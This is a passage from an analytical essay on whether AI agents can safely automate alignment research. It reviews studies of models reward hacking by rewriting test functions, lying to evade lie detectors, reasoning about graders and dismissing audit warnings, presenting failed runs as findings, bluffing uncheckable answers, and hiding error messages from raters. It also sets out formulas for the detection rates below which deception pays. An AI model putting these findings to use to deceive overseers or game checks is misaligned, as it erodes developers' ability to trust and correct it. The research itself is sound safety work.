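Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and had all published on at least one of the failings. The ideas covered seven of the ten failings, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. Giving them a human idea as a starting point made no measurable difference. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. But agents are also useful here because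 they can make repeated attempts cheaply. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers received $150.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 agents had about 60 hours to create training data for a slightly stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's safety training. The best of more than 50 attempts scored 65% in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The released version of Opus 4.8, with full training, scored 72%.

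Whether this work was worth doing still depended on people, who chose the failings and the benchmarks and read about 25 questions and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark before accepting it. Several benchmarks were needed because methods that agents developed against a single one did not generalise. The check on general abilities could reliably catch only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points, so all ten winning methods passed it even though they made their models worse at following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of attempts, though none of the winning methods came from cheating.

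The score guided the agents' search in this work, but their weights did not change. A developer could also train agents with the score as a reward, but grading could take a lot of compute. If grading each of the roughly 13,800 rollouts in the run by Mehta and colleagues took half an hour on a GPU, grading alone would take 6,900 GPU-hours. That is less than the whole DeepSWE run took, and a large company could afford it. If each experiment took a week on one GPU, grading would take 2.3 million GPU-hours.

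### Where the feedback runs out

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith sorts research into three categories by how people can evaluate it. "Number-go-up" research has a clear quantitative measure, while normal science requires researchers to design experiments and interpret them. In conceptual research, experiments and formal methods give little help, and people have to rely on "just thinking about it". He mentions philosophy and futurism as examples, and observes that humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement in them.

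The categories depend on the available evidence rather than on the kind of thinking involved. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because people could test it with mathematics and observations. All the training runs above and the agents' work on safety benchmarks are number-go-up work, or close to it.

Normal science is harder to reward, partly because someone has to decide what a result means. One critic of Carlsmith's essay gave an example from neuroscience. Some published measurements of how long cells take to reabsorb a chemical messenger are around 1 millisecond, and others are around 10. Repeating the experiments would confirm both figures. They may differ because one experiment measures a different process, how quickly the chemical leaves the gap between two cells. Carlsmith replied that an experiment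 can test this explanation once someone suggests it. The critic agreed that people can usually verify a flaw that a model points out, but asked how they would verify a model's assurance that a paper has no flaws.

In training, a grader can therefore reward a valid criticism much more easily than a justified conclusion that nothing is wrong. Developers could plant errors in papers and reward models for finding them. The models would then practice finding the kinds of errors developers think of planting, which may not include the ones that mislead a whole field.

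Current models do misinterpret results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its staff's regular work and graded the results by the standards it uses for employees. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Its code ran and produced numbers, so an automatic check for a completed experiment could easily have passed it.

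Models get even less feedback on their choice of problem. The models in Epoch's test could suggest promising research directions, but struggled to turn them into feasible experiments. The agents in Chen and colleagues' work mostly stayed with whatever dominated the existing literature, and 98% of the methods for reducing flattery followed the same basic approach. When the researchers added an AI judge that accepted only novel proposals, the novelty scores of the winning methods rose by more than half. In open-ended testing, one of the two resulting methods did much better and the other did worse. A judge can reward novelty, but it may take years of other people's work to show whether an unusual idea is valuable.

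Long projects make training slow as well as costly, because a model normally has to finish its rollouts before it can learn from them. DeepSWE needed 200 successive updates. If each rollout included a half-hour experiment, the experiments would add about four days to that training. Three-month experiments would add 50 years, however many computers the developer owned. Developers can overlap some of the work, and AI agents type faster than people, but neither shortens the experiments themselves. Developers can instead reward intermediate results, but then they again face the difficulty of judging whether a half-finished project is going well.

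Results from late 2026 fit this picture. In Epoch's October test, the best models met 65% of the requirements on average, and did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those requiring judgement. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a second round in November, none of six models met the employee standard on any task, although Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%. Epoch had removed one task from the earlier set, making basic charts, because a model could now usually do it acceptably in one try. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in under a month. The models still tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

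In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They report that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading agents. In one evaluation of open-ended research, agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose original authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, so they lacked some ability other than engineering.

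This doesn't prove that missing feedback caused the weakness, because open-ended tasks are also harder and longer, and there is less written material showing how experts do them. But if reward were in short supply, we would expect models to be strong at engineering and weaker at judging what to build, as we observe.

### Why safety research may get less feedback

The hopeful argument needs models that are useful for safety research in particular. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety work has more tasks that are hard to check than capabilities research, the work of making AI more able. A capabilities researcher trains a model, measures it on a benchmark and tries again. A safety researcher wants to know whether a powerful model would do something terrible once in use, and nobody can safely find out by deploying it. Researchers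 therefore rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and must judge how much these reveal about the real case.

Someone must also combine the evidence from different studies, which may share the same errors. Suppose, as a made-up example, that ten studies all suggest a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. But if all ten rest on the same assumption about how models behave, and that assumption has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that they all mislead is at least 5%. Reading any one study more carefully may not reveal the false assumption. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when the studies come from copies of one model, since the copies have the same training and probably the same blind spots.

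Most sciences correct errors like these through iteration, because a wrong conclusion eventually leads to a failed prediction. For the most dangerous systems, the failed prediction could be a catastrophe, so Bowkis and colleagues think agents have to make the difficult judgements well the first time. Their argument applies even if agents aren't trying to deceive anyone.

One attempt to forecast the order of events rated five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research, from 1 to 10, on how easily AI could speed them up. Capabilities research averaged 6.5 and safety research 5.2. Much of the gap came from the quality of feedback, which averaged 7.5 for capabilities and 3.4 for safety. It was highest for making training more efficient (9.1) and lowest for alignment theory (1.4). However, safety research is held back less by a shortage of computing power, so extra AI labour should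 help it more. Testing models for dangerous abilities, a safety area, rated higher overall than improving pretraining algorithms, which requires very large experiments.

The ratings averaged one person's judgement with the opinions of several chatbots. The forecaster warned that the results depend heavily on how much weight each factor gets. They mainly show what someone has to believe to expect capabilities research to speed up first.

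*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* takes up the same worry but argues only that safety research is not drastically different from other research. Carlsmith partly agrees. He thinks much safety work resembles ordinary science, which people evaluate fairly well. Where evaluation is hard, he expects companies to work on the problem because it also slows down capabilities research and commercial uses of AI. But he worries that they might solve it only after AI progress has become very fast. Chen and colleagues turned ten safety problems into scores that agents could improve, which supports his optimism about the measurable part of safety research. They also admit that some failings have no benchmarks, because they are new or too rare to have attracted attention.

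### Whether small skills add up to whole projects

Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that developers can combine skills learned on small tasks. This suggests that a model that learned from quick feedback to search the literature, write code, run experiments and criticise drafts might never need a reward for a whole research project.

The evidence for engineering is good. Training on shorter tasks helped Mehta and colleagues' model with much longer software projects. Anthropic's safety agents read, planned, coded and experimented in a loop for two days, with no human choosing their next step.

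In each of these examples, a checker could test the finished whole. Formal mathematics is the clearest case. If Lean accepts every lemma and the argument that joins them, the theorem is proved. In software, tests of the complete program can catch parts that work separately but not together. In a research project, no checker covers the connection between the parts. The literature review, code and statistics may all be correct, and the conclusion may still be wrong because the experiment measured the wrong thing.

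Bowkis and colleagues find the same weakness in proposals to split hard judgements into easier ones that people can check. Some of the pieces still require judgement. To decide whether a new model is safe, for instance, someone must judge how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misbehaving test model is, and experts may disagree. Combining the answers is also difficult if they are uncertain and share assumptions. Splitting still helps if people judge the pieces better than they would judge the whole. It is not yet known whether they do so for the questions that matter most in safety research.

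Practice at checkable tasks might also produce good judgement as a side effect. A model that learns to predict the results of honesty tests might come to understand what makes models honest, and so get better at designing such tests. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that this practice provides information only about the existing tests. If those tests measure honesty badly, a model can become excellent at predicting their results while learning little about honesty. Developers would be using this method because they couldn't grade the real task, so they would also struggle to tell whether the model's judgement had improved.

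Christiano's own version was more modest, because he expected many humans to take part at first. People can choose the problems, design the measurements and interpret the results, leaving the rest to models, which is roughly how Chen and colleagues divided the work. This division makes composition much more plausible, but the human work then limits the pace. If people do a tenth of the work and agents run experiments for the rest, making only the agents a hundred times faster speeds up the project about nine times.

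### The research that the first premise covers

The first premise is well supported for proving stated theorems, writing and repairing software, and improving a method against a trustworthy measurement. These tasks include a valuable share of AI research and some AI safety research. In ordinary experimental science, the premise applies much better to carrying out a study than to designing or interpreting it. It doesn't apply to choosing research directions, doing conceptual work or making the final judgement that a powerful system is safe.

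Models may still be useful where the premise fails, because they learn from pretraining as well as from reward, and people can do the parts of the research that models can't. Carlsmith hopes that large amounts of automated experimental work would improve the tools for evaluating everything else, such as methods for detecting scheming. Models could then do valuable work before dangerous deception emerges, even if they aren't good at all kinds of research. But this would depend on models honestly reporting the results of experiments that people can only partly check.

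Developers also want agents that can plan projects and write convincing reports, so they have a reason to train models on tasks that lack a checker. For these tasks, they have to ask a person or another model which answer is better. This works well for tasks such as everyday writing, where Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement is reliable. In difficult research, however, a mistaken argument that persuades the judge earns the same reward as a correct one.

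## Why deceiving overseers earns little usable reward

The second premise of the hopeful argument is that attempts to deceive overseers rarely earn reward, and overseers punish the attempts they catch. Training might give a model little reason to lie, or it might give the model reasons to lie but little information about how to lie well. The difference matters because overseers can easily notice a model that often lies clumsily, but may miss one that has had useful practice.

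### Few tasks depend on what an overseer believes

When a model is rewarded for a fix that passes a test suite or a proof that a checker finds valid, misleading a person earns it nothing extra. Lying to an overseer can increase the reward only when someone's belief affects the score, as when a reviewer grades a report or a monitor can take reward away. Even then, most useful lies would be about the work, such as falsely claiming to have run an experiment, since convincing the developers that it has no hidden aims would not help a model fix a bug.

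*AI Deception* (2025), a survey led by researchers at Peking University, argues that training often rewards deception by default when a system is misaligned, because hiding its goals or abilities can earn it more reward. But a model that hides its aims and behaves well throughout training earns full reward, as would an honest model that behaved the same way, so the reward doesn't favour concealment over honesty. The model with hidden aims also gets little practice at deceiving anyone, since it only has to do the task. Hiding an ability usually lowers reward in training, because the model has to do worse on purpose.

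### What one score leaves out

When a lie does earn reward, the model seldom learns whether the overseer believed it or just didn't check. Suppose a reviewer gives a reward of 1 to any report that seems sound, but checks only one report in ten. A crude lie that any check would expose still earns the reward 90% of the time, and a flawless lie earns it every time. The average difference is 0.1, whereas it would be 1 if the reviewer checked every report. Since training reinforces a behaviour in proportion to the difference in reward, it favours flawless lies over crude ones only a tenth as strongly. Lax checking therefore rewards lying but teaches the model little about how to lie well. Strict checking stops most lies from earning reward, but it gives the few good ones a much larger advantage over the rest.

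*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) shows how much this feedback can matter. Cundy and Gleave trained an 8-billion-parameter model on questions whose honest answers were awkward. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks the app's AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened. A lie detector that read the model's internal activity helped determine the scores. An undetected lie scored 2, the truth 1 and a caught lie −1.

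With GRPO, the model wrote several answers to each question and received a score for each. When the detector caught less than about 75% of lies, more than 85% of the trained model's answers were deceptive. Another method, direct preference optimization (DPO), used the same data but trained the model only on pairs of answers written in advance, so it got no feedback on its own lies. At realistic detection rates, the DPO-trained model lied less than 25% of the time. A monitor that scores every rollout gives a model thousands of scored lies to learn from, while an overseer who occasionally reads its work gives it far fewer.

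Because GRPO gives every part of an attempt the same credit, the model also doesn't learn which step gave a deception away. If an overseer catches a 50-step deception at step 37, the 36 steps that raised no suspicion become less likely too. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as a general bottleneck in training on long tasks, so it also slows learning to do research. But a developer can split a software project into parts with their own tests, while nobody separately scores each sentence of a lie.

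Better algorithms may partly remove this obstacle, even if nobody intends them to help deception. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that combines credit for the whole attempt with credit for individual steps, without extra rollouts. The method had the highest average success rates of those compared on simulated household chores and online shopping, and the same calculation would work on any behaviour that earned reward, including deception. However, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of such methods, reports that they have been tested only on attempts of 5 to 30 turns. It also describes credit assignment as largely unsolved when the reward comes from an uncertain learned judge, which is closer to an overseer's opinion than a test result is.

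### Changing overseers and lies without rehearsal

An overseer who discovers a lie can add a check that makes the same lie fail next time, whereas a theorem stays the same however many times a model tries to prove it. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes developers turning misbehaviour they catch in use into new tests, then improving models' results on those tests. It raises the concern that this could favour models that misbehave only when nobody is watching. Catching a deception can therefore stop it from working again, but it can also give later models a new test to practise against.

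How much changing the overseer helps depends on how different the new one is. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that a model which learned to get past one AI judge also fooled three others it had never trained against.

The deceptions that matter most are the hardest to practise. A model that tries to trick its developers into removing an important safeguard may get only one attempt, because a failure could lead them to retrain it or shut it down. The model would have to succeed at something far from anything it had practised, as in Yudkowsky's nanotechnology example, though he expects sufficiently capable systems to manage that. Lack of practice is less of an obstacle to small acts of sabotage. An agent that runs hundreds of safety experiments has hundreds of chances to misreport a result, and a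 misreported result may look like an ordinary mistake.

### When lying pays better than honest work

These obstacles affect how well a model learns to deceive, but whether training favours deceptive attempts at all depends on how much reward they earn compared with honest ones. Suppose a model can either do a task honestly or deceive the overseer into thinking it did. Apparent success earns a reward of *g*, and a caught deception receives a penalty of *c*. The detection rate *d* is the share of deceptive attempts that overseers catch. Honest work succeeds with probability *p*, and honest failure earns 0.

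On average, honest work earns *pg*, while deception earns *g* when it goes unnoticed and loses *c* when it doesn't. Deception therefore gains ground only if

(1 − *d*)*g* − *dc* > *pg*

which rearranges to

*d* < (1 − *p*) × *g* / (*g* + *c*)

If the penalty equals the reward, the right-hand side is (1 − *p*)/2. The table gives the detection rate below which deception pays, for three penalties:

| Honest pass rate | No penalty | Penalty equal to the reward | Penalty nine times the reward |
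|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 47.5% | 9.5% |
| 35% | 65% | 32.5% | 6.5% |
| 80% | 20% | 10% | 2% |

Deception thus earns more reward than honest work mainly where honest work usually fails and checking is weak. The detection rate must include attempts that nobody checks. An overseer who would recognise 90% of lies but reads only one report in five catches 18% of them. If the penalty equals the reward, lying then earns less on average than honest work on a task the model solves 80% of the time, but more on one it solves 5% of the time.

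As a model improves at a given task, honest work earns more reward, so deception has to go undetected more often to earn as much. But developers then move on to harder tasks, where honest work passes less often and may be harder for people to check. So the incentive to deceive doesn't necessarily fade as models become more capable.

The formula overstates the reward for deception because it assumes that an undetected lie always earns the full reward. But a false claim to have fixed a bug earns nothing if the project's tests still fail. The formula also leaves out false alarms, which reduce the reward for honest work.

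Wong and colleagues' experiments come close to a direct test. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems with a loophole that let the model write its own version of the function that ran the tests. Exploiting the loophole is reward hacking rather than deception, but the rewards can be compared in the same way. A solution earned 3 points for passing and 0.5 for being valid code. In some runs, a simulated monitor with random errors subtracted 3 points whenever it reported a hack. When the monitor was right 90% of the time, hacking earned an average of 0.8 points, while an honest attempt earned about 1.25, given a solve rate of about 35% and some false alarms. With the same solve rate, hacking and honest work would earn the same if the monitor were right about 82% of the time. At 70%, hacking would earn 1.4 points and honest work 0.65.

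Without a monitor, the formula favours hacking whenever the model's honest attempts sometimes fail. On hard problems, of which the model could solve about 20% at the start, it ended up hacking in all ten runs. On an easier set, with a starting rate of 49%, it did so in only six of ten runs, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. The formula shows which behaviour training favours, but not how quickly the model will learn it. When honest solutions are common, hacking has a smaller advantage, and the model may never try it often enough for that advantage to matter.

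Cundy and Gleave gave a reward of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a caught lie, so lying should earn more than telling the truth only if the detector catches less than a third of lies. Yet their GRPO models mostly lied even when the detector had caught up to about 70% of lies before training. The models had shifted towards the kinds of lies the detector missed, so it caught a much smaller share of the lies they actually told. A developer who measures the detection rate before training can therefore badly underestimate how much reward deception will earn.

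When the detector caught about 90% of lies, the models became mostly honest, although some undetected lies remained in the training data. Cundy and Gleave think these were too few for the separate model that predicted rewards to learn that such lies were rewarded. This supports the argument from sparse reward, but they expect larger models to learn the same thing from fewer examples.

### What a penalty teaches

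*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) studies the effects of rewards and penalties separately. A penalty for a caught lie trains the model to produce that lie less often, but gives it no example of a lie that would have worked. According to *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025), the probability removed from the lie goes mostly to whatever the model was already likely to write instead.

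Punishing one lie at a time works much better on a model that is already mostly honest. Suppose a model gives an honest answer 90% of the time, one lie 6% of the time and another lie 4% of the time. If punishment makes the first lie 5 percentage points less likely, and the other two answers gain those points in proportion to how likely they already were, the honest answer gains 4.8 points and the second lie gains 0.2. Now suppose the model is honest only 10% of the time and tells the two lies 60% and 30% of the time. If punishment takes 20 points from the first lie, the second lie gains 15 and the honest answer gains only 5.

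In one training run, a penalty did move a model towards honest work. *HACKTRACE* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on programming problems and subtracted a monitor's cheating score from the reward. Correct solutions without cheating rose to 16–17% of attempts, compared with 3–6% under ordinary GRPO.

GRPO compares rollouts within a group, so a penalty provides no training signal when every rollout receives the same one. If one lie goes unnoticed, training reinforces it, but the model is then learning from a successful lie. A penalty that varies with the monitor's suspicion can give one caught lie a higher reward than another, and may favour useless answers. When Wong and colleagues used large penalties of this kind, 40% of runs collapsed into worthless answers, such as a program that only printed "Hello, world!". These programs earned nothing for solving the problem, but the monitor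 penalised them less than other failed attempts.

Leaving out penalties can also fail. In other runs, Wong and colleagues used a perfect detector to remove every successful hack from the training data without penalising it, and the model still learned to hack in four of ten runs. Some solutions that replaced the tests also solved the problem correctly, so they stayed in the data and earned reward. The model kept learning to replace the tests because these solutions were rewarded and no penalty discouraged it.

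All of these effects weaken as deceptive attempts become rare, because most groups then contain no lie to reward or punish. So a rare tendency to deceive can survive a lot of training without getting much better or worse. *F-GRPO* (2026) adds that options the model doesn't try tend to lose some probability when it earns reward for others. Deception might therefore slowly become rarer even if overseers don't catch it, but the model would not necessarily forget how to deceive.

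### Whether a model can guess its grader

*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, a post from November 2025, offers a broader reason to expect models to get little practice at deception. It starts with DeepSeek-R1, which can plan, knows a lot about AI training and sometimes hacks its rewards, yet showed no scheming in its written reasoning on ordinary training tasks. An earlier version, R1-Zero, showed none either, even though nobody had trained its reasoning to look harmless.

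According to the post, most reinforcement learning makes a model better at tasks it is already trying to do. The author estimates that R1's training run lasted 10,000 steps, and thinks R1 was probably trying as hard as it could at mathematics after the first 10. The remaining 99.9% of training taught it which mathematical techniques worked. The author thinks everything a model learns in such a run would fit into a few megabytes, and the part that makes it try hard and use what it knows into a few kilobytes at most.

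These are rough guesses, and a small early change in how a model approaches every task could matter more than thousands of later techniques. The author responds that models don't know how developers will grade them and would struggle to work it out. Training can more easily produce a model that tries hard in the intended way than one that reasons about its graders from first principles. The author also expects the largely benign human writing in pretraining to keep influencing how models reason. The author had put the chance that the first AIs able to speed up alignment research tenfold would be schemers at about 25%. These considerations lowered that estimate to about 15%, which the author still considers high.

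A commenter replied that the claim about guessing was plainly wrong for OpenAI's models. The commenter cited a checkpoint of o3 (a copy saved during training) from late in its reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training, which reasoned about what the reward might be "to a truly absurd degree". The post's author answered that the published examples came from scenarios designed to tempt models into misbehaving, and limited the original claim to ordinary training. The commenter replied that the model had no assigned goal in some of the scenarios, and that OpenAI had not reported what happened in its ordinary training tasks. The commenter thought that R1 doesn't scheme because it has no hidden long-term goals, and that developers might create such goals by training models on longer tasks.

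Schoen and Nitishinskaya's 2026 study of the same training run supports the commenter's claim about how common this reasoning was. They define "metagaming" as reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario, such as wondering about hidden tests. Metagaming increased during training, including on OpenAI's difficult internal engineering tasks, which were not designed to tempt the model. In a scenario about falsifying logs, it increased while the total amount of reasoning stayed about the same. It is therefore unlikely that models think about their graders only when a prompt encourages them to.

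A model that thinks about its grader can still guess wrong about what the grader wants. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research described the model reasoning for pages, correctly recognising an alignment test, and then deciding that the testers wanted the misaligned answer. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare across the training tasks in the period Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined. They suspect that metagaming is broadly useful for earning reward, but its increase during training doesn't prove that it helped.

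The late checkpoint can work hard to use a clue about the reward. *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes prompts that told models to do one thing while hinting that something else would earn reward. The checkpoint followed the hint even when it had to decode it from Brainfuck, an almost unreadable programming language. It sometimes did so after a warning that an audit was nearly certain, or that people would review its reasoning if it used the hint. It often concluded in its reasoning that the threat of review was a bluff. The penalty in the formula above actually lowers reward during training. A warning in a prompt may not have the same effect, especially on a model that has not yet been through safety training.

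People still disagree about how to interpret this reasoning. *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* argues that many bad habits in current models are reflexes left over from training, which persist even when they no longer please anyone. Such reflexes would do little to help a model deceive an unfamiliar overseer. One commenter suggests that realistic prompts and complex grading criteria make the reward harder to guess, so a model may do best by doing what the user wants.

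The November 2025 post describes "robust sycophancy" as the kind of task that most worries its author. In such a task, a model has to guess what result the developer hopes for, produce consistent evidence for it, and handle any questions the developer uses to decide the reward. The author was unsure what this would look like in practice. Writing a research report comes close if the person grading it already hopes for a particular result and can check only some of the evidence.

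## How imperfect grading pays for false claims

The main objection to the second premise is that research tasks themselves reward deception whenever the grader accepts a false claim of success. If a model can't fix a bug but reports that it has, and the grader accepts the report, training reinforces the false claim just as it would a real fix. This can happen in any rollout where honest work might fail, so feedback could favour false claims as often as it favours research.

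The problem is worst where a grader can confirm one answer but not its opposite. For example, a grader can confirm that a research paper has a flaw, but not that it has none. In November 2026, Bottman and Oblomkov published experiments that reproduce this asymmetry in tasks small enough to measure.

### A bluff that always pays

In their leading example, a model has to say whether a short Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the function fails, and a program can confirm the failure by running the function on that input. Tests cannot prove the answer "correct", so the grader can only reward it when no test fails. The grader therefore also rewards "correct" for every buggy function whose bug the tests miss. In those cases the answer is a bluff, meaning a false claim that earns a reward because the grader cannot check it.

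One function in the experiment was supposed to return the nth term of an arithmetic progression, but it multiplied the step by *n* − 2 instead of *n* − 1. For a progression that starts at 1 and goes up by 2, it gave 7 as the fifth term instead of 9. Before reinforcement learning, a small coding model's most likely answer was that the function was correct. But in eight random attempts, the model produced a valid counterexample three times.

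Suppose a bluff pays *b*, a working counterexample pays *r*, and a share *p* of the model's counterexamples work. A bluff earns *b* every time, while an honest attempt earns *pr* on average. GRPO pushes the model towards whichever earns more, so honesty should survive when

*pr* / *b* > 1

If a bluff and a successful honest answer get the same reward, honest attempts can't get more on average than bluffs, and they get less if they ever fail. The small coding model's counterexamples worked 73.5% of the time, so if a bluff got a reward of 0.3, a working counterexample would need more than about 0.41 for honesty to get more on average. Penalties for caught lies don't help, because the grader never catches this bluff. The developer has to increase the reward for the honest answer or make the model better at producing it.

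### A checker against a lottery

Bottman and Oblomkov describe honesty as a race because the model's success rate can rise during training. They studied this race mostly on logic puzzles, in which the model receives some facts and rules and has to decide whether a goal statement follows from them. It can support the answer "derivable" with a proof, and "underivable" with a list of everything that does follow. They gave a reward of 0.6 for "derivable" without a valid proof, to imitate the uncheckable answer in the code example.

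Copies of a model with 3 billion parameters were trained under two reward schemes. In one, a checker rewarded "underivable" only if the model's list was right. In the other, a lottery rewarded "underivable" at random, with a probability equal to the starting model's success rate. Both gave the same average reward at first, but only the checker gave a model more reward for improving.

At a ratio of 0.95, just below the threshold, they trained four copies under each reward for 160 steps. The starting model was about 99% honest, meaning it recognised nearly all the underivable puzzles. Under the lottery, all four copies ended at 0–1% honesty. Under the checker, honesty fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. Bluffs earned more than honest attempts at first, but valid attempts also earned more than invalid ones, so the remaining attempts improved. The success rate rose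 from 77% to about 86%, which raised the ratio to about 1.06, and honesty then earned more than bluffing.

Such recoveries happened only in a narrow range. At a ratio of 0.93, one of two checked runs had recovered by step 100. At 0.80, every run collapsed, and one fell from 85% honest at step 20 to 1% at step 40. For harder puzzles at 0.92, the researchers recorded in advance a predicted 4–13% chance of recovery for each checked run. None of the three recovered, although they ended at 20–47% honest, compared with at most 0.2% under the lottery.

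These results partly support the hopeful argument. Accurate feedback on honest work can lead a model to prefer it over a bluff that gets slightly more reward, provided the model improves before it stops trying. But feedback from a grader who can't tell good research from bad is more like the lottery. If a reviewer approves honest reports equally often whether or not the model has improved, the reward for honest work never catches up with the reward for bluffing.

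### Paying too little and paying too much

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the threshold in seven conditions. Four used logic puzzles that needed proofs two or three levels deep, each depth with and without extra practice beforehand that rewarded only valid evidence. Two used small coding models. The last used grade-school mathematics and guaranteed a reward for "I don't know", so a model that collapsed would falsely claim ignorance.

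The table shows where runs under the checker went from collapse (at most 20% honest at the end) to survival (at least 60%).

| Condition | Success rate before training | Nearest ratio at which all runs collapsed | Nearest ratio at which all runs survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level puzzles | 77% | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Two-level puzzles, extra practice | 86% | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Three-level puzzles | 66% | 0.80 | 1.07 |
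| Three-level puzzles, extra practice | 77% | none | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder | 73.5% | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 70.8% | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 70.1% | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run above 1 ended in collapse. That is a good record for a rule with no fitted constants, though most entries are based on one or two runs and the gaps for code are wide.

Those gaps are wide because coding runs just above the threshold get worse before they get better. Training also includes correct programs, and rewarding "correct" on those makes the model more likely to say it about buggy ones. This effect fades once the model nearly always recognises correct programs, since groups of identical answers teach it little. At a ratio of 1.25, the Qwen model went from recognising 66% of buggy programs to none by step 30 and recovered only to 39% by step 100, so a developer who looked only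 at step 30 would have concluded that training had taught the model to bluff.

The reward for counterexamples can also be set too high. From measurements made before training, Bottman and Oblomkov calculated that a ratio above about 2.2 would also push models to report bugs in correct programs. At a ratio of 2, the two coding models still called 79% and 78% of correct programs correct, about as many as before training. At a ratio of 3, the figures were 45% and 52%. A developer training a model to review research could have the same difficulty setting a reward for finding flaws that is high enough to prevent false reassurance without causing false alarms.

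The order of training matters too. On the three-level puzzles, the same rewards that made an ordinary model only 4–15% honest left a model that had extra practice first at least 67% honest in all three runs. This suggests that developers should build skill under strict checkers before moving to tasks they can only partly check.

### What a collapsed model still represents

A model that answers "derivable" to every puzzle may no longer be able to tell derivable puzzles from underivable ones, or it may still detect the difference but not report it. To find out, Bottman and Oblomkov used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They fitted it before reinforcement learning and applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models. Given one derivable and one underivable puzzle, the probe still ranked them correctly 92–99% of the time, so the models could still detect the difference.

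But the scores of the underivable puzzles had shifted, so the probe, with its original cutoff, now classed 55–98% of them as derivable, in line with the models' answers. The probe results show that information about the truth remained inside the models. They are weaker evidence that a model treated each bluff as false while making it, which strategic deception would require.

All these models were small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and trained for no more than 200 steps on purpose-built tasks. The training also rewarded bluffs by design. In the coding experiments, hidden tests could have exposed every buggy program, but the reward did not depend on them. The threshold also depends on the algorithm. The researchers calculate that standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, would have lowered the threshold for one of their models to the point where both answers received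 the same reward.

The bluff in these experiments also takes no skill. It is a one-word answer that works every time, so training can make it more common but not more skillful. A model gets practice at deceiving well when some false claims pass and others fail, depending on how it presents them. Human graders can provide that kind of feedback.

### Raters who see only part of the work

When no program can grade a task, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a sample of a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and those predictions become the reward. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out which behaviour RLHF rewards when the people judging see only part of what happened.

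In one example, an agent installs graphics software, and the rater sees only a log of the results. The agent can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. If it does and the installation fails, the log shows nothing, and the rater has to guess whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. If raters think hiding is unlikely, they rate this log higher than one with an error in it, and RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors.

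The general result compares the behaviour that RLHF would favour, given unlimited feedback, with the behaviour that is actually best. Suppose honest work is worth 10 points but looks worth 9 to the rater, while some other behaviour is worth 6 but looks worth 10. The rater underrates honest work by 1 point and overrates the other behaviour by 4. RLHF favours the worse behaviour only because these errors total 5 points, which is more than the 4-point difference in true value.

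Lang and colleagues prove that a worse behaviour that wins in this way must show at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, the rater overestimates the work more than they would have overestimated the best behaviour. In overjustification, the model gives up real value to make the rater underestimate its work less. The example above has both, since overestimation rises from 0 to 4 and underestimation falls from 1 to 0. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting detailing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

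The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. The problem would disappear if the rater knew exactly how the model tends to behave and reasoned perfectly. "Deceptive" describes the effect on the rater, whatever the model intends, so even hiding bad luck that the model couldn't control can count. The theorem describes the end point of unlimited training, so it doesn't show how quickly a model would learn to mislead people, or whether it could mislead more careful ones.

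As a possible remedy, Lang and colleagues calculated the reward in a way that accounts for what the rater can't see. This produced the best behaviour in three of four toy cases where ordinary RLHF had gone wrong, though one of the three was by luck. The method also requires knowing what the rater believes about the parts they can't see.

### Models that became more convincing

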